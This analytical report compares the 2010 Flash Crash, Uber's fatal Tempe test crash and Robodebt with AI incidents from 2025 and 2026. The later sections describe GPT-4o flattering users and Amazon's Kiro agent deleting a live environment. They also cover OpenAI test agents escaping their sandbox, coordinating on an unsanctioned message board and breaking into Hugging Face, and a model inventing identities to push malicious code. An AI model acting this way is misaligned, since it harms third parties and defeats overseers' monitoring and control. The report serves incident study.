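On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices suddenly collapsed. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by about 9 per cent, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. Investigators found no trader who had typed billions instead of millions, the "fat finger" error first suspected as the cause.

Staff from two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon. They published their findings on 30 September 2010, as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their account centres on the E-mini, a contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index of American shares or insure themselves against a fall in it. Bad news about European debt had made investors nervous all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the money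 waiting to buy E-minis was less than half what it had been that morning. Then the following happened, in Eastern time:

- At 2:32, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the minute before. It had no limit on price or time.
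- Over the next nine minutes, high-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts. Such firms make small profits on huge numbers of very fast trades, and they rarely keep anything for long.
- From 2:41 to 2:44, the high-frequency firms were selling too, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
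- At 2:45:13, few other buyers remained, and the fast firms were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped by another 1.7 per cent.
- At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, because the orders already waiting would have pushed the price down too far.
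- At 2:45:33, trading resumed. Some sellers had gone and some buyers had returned, so the price steadied and began to rise. CME Group, which owns the exchange, recorded a rally of more than 40 points in three minutes.
- The fund company's program went on selling until about 2:51, by which time prices were rising fast.

The program based its selling on the previous minute's trading volume, so it sold more when the fast firms traded more. For example, if the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If the fast firms then passed contracts back and forth and the total doubled to 100,000, the program would sell 9,000, even though there were no new buyers. Whoever chose the rule probably assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, which is usually true.

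The same fund company had sold a similar quantity before without causing a crash. That time, people did some of the trading by hand, the programs took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number sold in about 20 minutes. This comparison suggests the speed of the sale mattered, although investors were also unusually nervous that day.

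A second breakdown followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price movement so that a person could check the data for errors. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers and sellers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for one cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' earlier prices.

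The exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone at once, giving a tightly coupled market, in Perrow's sense, five seconds of slack. The firms' pauses did harm, since everyone else kept trading with fewer partners. Regulators soon extended market-wide pauses to individual shares.

### Disagreement about the cause, and a prosecution

Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, took the findings to mean that there was "no one culprit". Much of the press still focused on the large sale, and Kyle and Obizhaeva note that newspapers identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to CME Group, traders exchanged 5.7 million of the relevant E-mini contracts that day, so the fund company's 75,000 were only 1.3 per cent of the total. But CME Group owns the exchange and had an interest in defending its market, and the day's total is a poor measure of how many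 buyers were left at 2:45.

Economists have continued to disagree about which interaction mattered most. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual trades and found that the high-frequency firms did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell. The firms therefore did not panic, but their normal behaviour offered no protection. Menkveld and Yueshen's paper of the same name (2018) presents what it calls "suggestive evidence" that the usual trading between markets broke down, so a seller in one market had to depend on the buyers there. Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) puts more weight on the large number of separate markets where people could trade the same shares. Yueshen wrote in an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research with Menkveld that nobody yet understood the true cause.

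None of these explanations requires anyone to have wanted a crash. In April 2015, however, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London and had used a program for spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. On the day of the crash, the program ran for more than four hours in total and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts these orders at $170 million to over $200 million, or 20 to 29 per cent of all visible offers to sell E-minis at the time.

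Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. In January 2020, after prosecutors praised his help with other cases, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His admission is weak evidence about what moved the market, because the original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, which gave him a strong reason to plead guilty.

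The timing also suggests that Sarao does not deserve most of the blame. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had used it on more than 400 trading days over five years, and there was no comparable crash on the other days. Fortune (2016) reported that Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and two academics from Santa Cruz studied the trading and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. Still, false offers to sell could have frightened away buyers earlier in the afternoon and left the market weaker when the large sale began.

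If the crash could not have happened without the spoofing, it would count as misuse under the test in the first section. The regulators claimed only that Sarao contributed, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim, so it makes more sense to class the crash as unintended. That conclusion is less secure than it looked in 2010, because the regulators had full access to trading records but did not identify Sarao in their findings. They charged him almost five years after the crash. Investigators can explain in detail how harm spread and still miss someone who was deliberately making it worse.

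### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise.

Tempe's police chief soon told a newspaper that Herzberg had come out of the shadows, that the crash would have been hard for any driver to avoid, and that Uber was probably not at fault. A dashcam video seemed to support this, since she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) checked the site at night and found that people could see much further than the video suggested. In a test, a police officer driving towards the spot could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet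 (194 metres) away.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
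| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

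Whenever the software changed its label for the woman crossing the road, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her steady movement as a series of new objects, most of them with no direction of movement. When the label stayed the same briefly, the software assumed that anything it had labelled a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian.

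Uber's staff knew that people crossed there, but the software's design did not account for jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had often met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road.

The braking rules made things worse. When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it slowed gently and sounded an alarm.

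In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before it. When the delay began, the car could no longer have stopped in time without braking harder than the software allowed, but braking immediately would still have reduced the speed at which it hit the pedestrian.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. But when the British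 testing organisation Thatcham Research re-enacted the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

These details change Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the car detected the victim in time but engineers under pressure to impress had switched off the emergency brake. The car did detect Herzberg early, but its software did not recognize that she was in danger until it was nearly too late. Commentators who first blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right. Uber gave the NTSB technical reasons for its braking decisions, none of which involved impressing a chief executive.

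### The operator and the company

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, probably enough to prevent the crash.

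The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The investigation had so far moved the blame from the victim to the employee closest to the crash.

The NTSB also explained why nobody had corrected the operator. People monitor machines poorly when the machines rarely fail, a problem closely related to automation bias. The NTSB cited evidence of this from industries such as aviation. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her job was mainly to wait for something to go wrong, so a rule against phones was unlikely to be enough.

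Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and gave both jobs to the driver. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if the driver used a phone. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The change is the clearest sign of pressure to deploy in the NTSB's account. It fits Vaughan's theory in one respect, because Uber had removed a precaution about five months before the crash and nothing serious had happened in the meantime.

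Uber could have detected operators' phone use because a camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. The company still caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at recordings of the operator in this crash, who had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

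The self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no full-time safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with someone in the car. The NTSB listed the company's weak assessment of risk and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture.

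In this case, "safety culture" refers to specific decisions, and Uber's later changes show that it could have made different ones. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, each car had two people in it, a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and the company had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In a simulation by Uber, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber had an interest in that result because it wanted to return to the road, but the evidence from the frequency change doesn't depend on a simulation. Within months of the crash, Uber removed the obstacle that had kept the Volvo system switched off, which no one had done before Herzberg died.

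No one at Uber meant to hurt the woman, and the car's software had no representation of a person it was about to hit, so the harm was clearly unintended. It is less certain how much pressure to deploy contributed. Uber wanted more cars on the road, but it might have run a careless test programme even without competitors.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It demanded $1.73 billion that more than 400,000 people did not lawfully owe, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

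Australian welfare payments depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period. The scheme compared these records with the income people had declared to the welfare agency. Where the figures disagreed and the person could not explain why, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging.

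Suppose a benefit pays $540 a fortnight. A person can earn $100 a fortnight before the payment is reduced, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $540 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

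| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $540 | $90 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $540 | $540 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She told the truth and owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of $5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. It fails for people whose earnings vary, and many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the royal commission, singled out students because the academic year does not match the tax year. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the welfare policies governments had developed since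 the 1980s.

At first, the blame fell on the people who received the debts. The letters implied that they had declared too little income, and in December 2016 the minister responsible said on television that people who owed money might go to prison. When the errors became public, the scheme's nickname implied that a robot was at fault. The commission shifted attention to the ministers and officials who had designed, defended and continued the scheme.

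### How the checks disappeared

Before the scheme, officials had looked into roughly 20,000 mismatches a year. They could ask employers for pay records, and usually tried to establish what someone had earned before they demanded money. The government removed these checks in stages:

1. It stopped asking employers as a matter of course and told the people concerned to explain the difference themselves. Some had to find payslips for jobs they had left years before.
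2. During 2016 it moved the process online. Computers selected the cases, sent the letters and calculated the debts, in many cases without any official looking at the result. The number of letters rose to around 20,000 a week.
3. If someone did not answer, or could not find the payslips, the system used averaging. Silence therefore produced a debt, even if the letter had gone to an old address.
4. Private debt collectors pursued some of the people who did not pay.

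The software worked as specified throughout, so this was the kind of accident that Leveson's theory describes. Officials had once used averaging mainly as a last resort and could reject a result that made no sense. Once the system applied averaging automatically, one weak assumption affected everyone whose earnings varied.

Robodebt is an imperfect example of gradual delegation, however, because the steps took little more than a year and carried out a plan that ministers had approved to save over a billion dollars. It is better evidence of what happens after delegation, when the volume of decisions has grown so much that the previous staff could not resume checking them even if asked.

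### Warnings that did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services raised its main legal problem when they advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The proposal that went to cabinet in early 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, records the commission's finding that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

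In *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), the member of parliament Andrew Wilkie reports hearing from distressed constituents and warning ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, each ruling helped the person who had brought the case but did not change the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports "numerous" such decisions and several inquiries by oversight bodies.

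In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not legally defensible, but the department never had the advice finalised. The government did not stop relying on averaging until November 2019, when it was facing a case in the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt that relied on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised.

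The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that "might have operated" to end the scheme, including the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. Competent lawyers reviewed the scheme before it began and again while it was running, and a single such review could have stopped it. But none of the checks both clearly found the scheme unlawful and had the power to stop it. The tribunal could cancel only the debt in front of it, and the department controlled much of the information that the Ombudsman received.

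This record makes Robodebt the hardest of these cases to call unintended. The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In a sealed chapter, it recommended that authorities consider civil or criminal action against individuals. There is no sign that officials wanted to invent debts for their own sake, but the test in the first section also excludes harm that someone knew would follow.

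Officials were probably reckless in raising the early debts, since those who had seen the 2014 advice knew that the scheme might be unlawful and went ahead. The debts from the last year or so are closer to deliberate harm. By then the department had tribunal rulings and a law firm's draft advice against it, but it kept sending demands each fortnight to people who, according to that advice, did not owe the money.

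## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 in detail

For most AI incidents since 2025, the fullest account comes from the organisation whose system was involved, which chose what to publish. The Robodebt commission, by contrast, could force a government to hand over its records. OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute have admitted a lot. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about one outage, and much about the outages of November 2026 remains unexplained.

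### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

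By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

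Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose someone asks about a poor plan to spend their savings on a shop, and a candid answer scores two points more than a flattering one. If each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.8, the candid answer is still ahead by 1.2 when any one change is tested alone, but the flattering answer is ahead by 0.4 when all three are combined.

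OpenAI therefore depended on its checks of the combined model, which gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
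| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the document that sets out how its models should behave explicitly discourages it. Other OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. None of the testers named sycophancy as the problem with this update.

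OpenAI released a model with good scores even though some testers felt uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a company that stopped for every vague objection would release very little. But the user trial deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well whether or not its answers were any good. The testers' unease was vaguer evidence, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

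The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered misuse, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could pass. OpenAI was extending its tests of deception and false statements, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block its release, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. The first promise matters most because it allows testers' judgement to stop the release of a model that scores well. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they would usually not know that OpenAI had held a release back.

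Nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events, but the explanation is less certain because it comes from OpenAI itself, which described it as an early assessment. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but did not measure the harm or estimate how many people the update had affected. The case is weak evidence about pressure from competitors, because OpenAI's review shows little sign of a race with a rival. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. The case is good evidence that a routine release can go wrong when the measurements miss what matters.

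### The Amazon outage and Kiro

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was responsible. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, several anonymous employees told the newspaper that Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing set-up it was working on.

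Amazon published a rebuttal, which GeekWire described as unusually pointed. An AWS spokesperson told the trade magazine CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The company also stressed that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, according to the statement in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

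| | Amazon's account | The employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Someone had set the access permissions wrongly | Kiro deleted and recreated a working environment |
| Part played by AI | A coincidence, since any tool or a manual action could have done the same | The agent chose the action by itself |
| Human review | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Engineers let the agent act without anyone stepping in |
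| Number of AWS outages | One, and the claim of a second is false | At least two |

These accounts are mostly compatible. Kiro could delete the environment because of its permissions, and the employees describe what it did with them. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed approval from two people before it could push a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which a mistake had made broader than intended. The approval step seems to have been missing here, whereas in the online shop example an engineer approved a deletion based on bad information.

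Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could happen with "any developer tool or manual action", a phrase that appears in Briefly's digest of an Engadget article. An engineer with too much access could also have deleted the environment, but someone asked to repair a live service might hesitate or ask a colleague first. To settle this, Amazon would have to publish how often people and agents with the same access take such drastic steps, and it has an obvious interest in protecting a product it sells.

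After the outages, Amazon added mandatory reviews and training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. Correcting permissions would not have required new reviews, so their addition suggests that Amazon also saw a gap in who checked the work, though a review would catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

Amazon already had a rule that two people should approve Kiro's changes, so it knew before the outage that those changes could do damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro and were tracking it closely. This is a clear sign of pressure to deploy, but nothing public connects the target to the engineers involved in December. AWS also had a worse outage in October, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat,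 Venmo and other services. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, so AWS can have large failures without a coding agent.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after problems on Amazon's shopping site kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. More than 22,000 users reported trouble. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times then described internal documents about a "trend of incidents" whose causes included changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* mocked the company for publishing two such rebuttals in three weeks.

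In March, Amazon said its systems had allowed one team's mistake to do more damage than it should have. Its explanation of the December incident was similar. In both cases the company admits that a safeguard failed to contain an error, and disputes only whether AI was at all to blame. Knowing that the safeguard failed is more useful for preventing another outage than settling whether AI was to blame.

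### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

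This is a boundary case because at least some of the models seem to have known that they were breaking the rules. But OpenAI also had warnings that it did not use, which looks much like the organisational failures in earlier sections. Many copies of the models, called agents, were supposed to be working alone on separate tasks, but they had started leaving one another messages on an improvised message board.

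| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and others with internet access they should not have had | Leaders of the later security response did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
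| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in to its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |

The June entry comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the security team responded by rebuilding the broken service, which also erased the message board. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. The team's leaders had not known how important the original was, although colleagues had seen agents using it six weeks earlier. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox who understood the danger could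 not get a warning to the plants.

In its technical report, as quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter summary, it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right at least for 27 June, because by then staff had traced the alert to the agents' unauthorised communication and still let the test continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, and has not explained why the observation in May did not reach the people who needed it.

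### Safeguards and monitoring during the test

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the protections it gives to customers' versions of its models. Leaving out some of them made sense, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. Monitoring, however, need not make a model less capable. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it did not use them on these tests. It was therefore probably watching its staff's coding agents more closely than the agents it had told to break into software.

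OpenAI later estimated that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses, which were missing in this case, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The second estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI made the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction might have left some attacks. If 500 of 50,000 runs would otherwise attack something, five would remain, and in July one agent's discovery could spread to the others through the message board.

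The test also gave the agents a strong reason to keep trying. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks in the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Most of the agents had the correct answer to their task before they turned to Hugging Face. They kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

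Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its own part in it. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, because of the attack. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

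OpenAI then delayed its largest training runs and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing in which the model can use tools and meets a set level of ability. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible.

The new rules for handling alerts may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI will lose some research time whenever an alarm is hard to interpret, and the rule will only work if managers accept that loss.

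### Whether the models knew

In reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal still needed solving. Other agents read the message board, decided that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. Earlier accounts had made the models sound innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they had not known they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

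Under the test in the first section, written reasoning of this kind is evidence that a system acted knowingly, though it is not conclusive for every agent. One agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a message from another agent as permission. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The break-in is therefore best classed as at least partly rogue AI rather than as unintended harm. The missed warnings are still evidence about how organisations behave, because OpenAI's staff did not intend what happened.

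The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, also had a boundary case that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replays the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that they were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations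 where it said, when asked directly, that real people would suffer.

AISI had not set up live monitoring for the exercise. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security software detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents at AI companies and AISI had different causes, but that in all of them "they weren't being monitored". AISI is now adding live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

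### The outages of November 2026

In the week to 17 November 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted American offices, airports and banks. They came so close together that many people suspected a cyberattack or a rogue AI. The explanations that the organisations and officials gave were more ordinary:

| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other office services, for almost 24 hours | In part, a failure during a server upgrade |
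| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network behind air traffic control, which stopped all departures for four hours | Work on the network overloaded older equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at several other large banks | A "software bug" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Some internal systems | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |
| Apple | Several online services | An internal update |

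Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also did not believe that rogue AI or foreign attackers were responsible (Walsh, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*, 2026).

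The grounding of flights on 13 November is the best explained of these failures, though the explanation has changed. It delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*). The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router and routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Officials later said that replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas had flooded the network with more data than an older system could handle.

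On 1 December, a contractor said that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, according to AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). The head of the FAA also told Congress that day that the trouble began when workers installed a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Both accounts can be true, but they emphasise different equipment, which may matter when the FAA and its contractors argue over who should pay. AI plays no part in either account, so the grounding does not belong among AI incidents, although it resembles the accidents that Perrow described, in which new and old parts affect each other in ways that nobody expected.

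The evidence for a link to AI is stronger for the NSA and bank outages, but it is second-hand. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's office told Fortune that botched security patches were connected to these outages. Security patches are software changes that close flaws, and AI had been finding flaws much faster than before. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that the heads of banks and the NSA had blamed such patches when they spoke to Congress.

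Warner's own statement was more cautious. He called his assessment preliminary and did not name the affected systems, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). He said that AI was exposing flaws at unprecedented speed and that the pressure to install fixes quickly could significantly strain systems. In his view, the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems rather than malicious activity, but he did not establish a common cause for the outages. The NSA publicly mentioned only scheduled maintenance, and Chase only a bug. Both statements are consistent with the account from Warner's office, because staff often install patches during maintenance and a patch can contain a bug, but neither confirms it. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News on 24 November that "no one has fully explained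 anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

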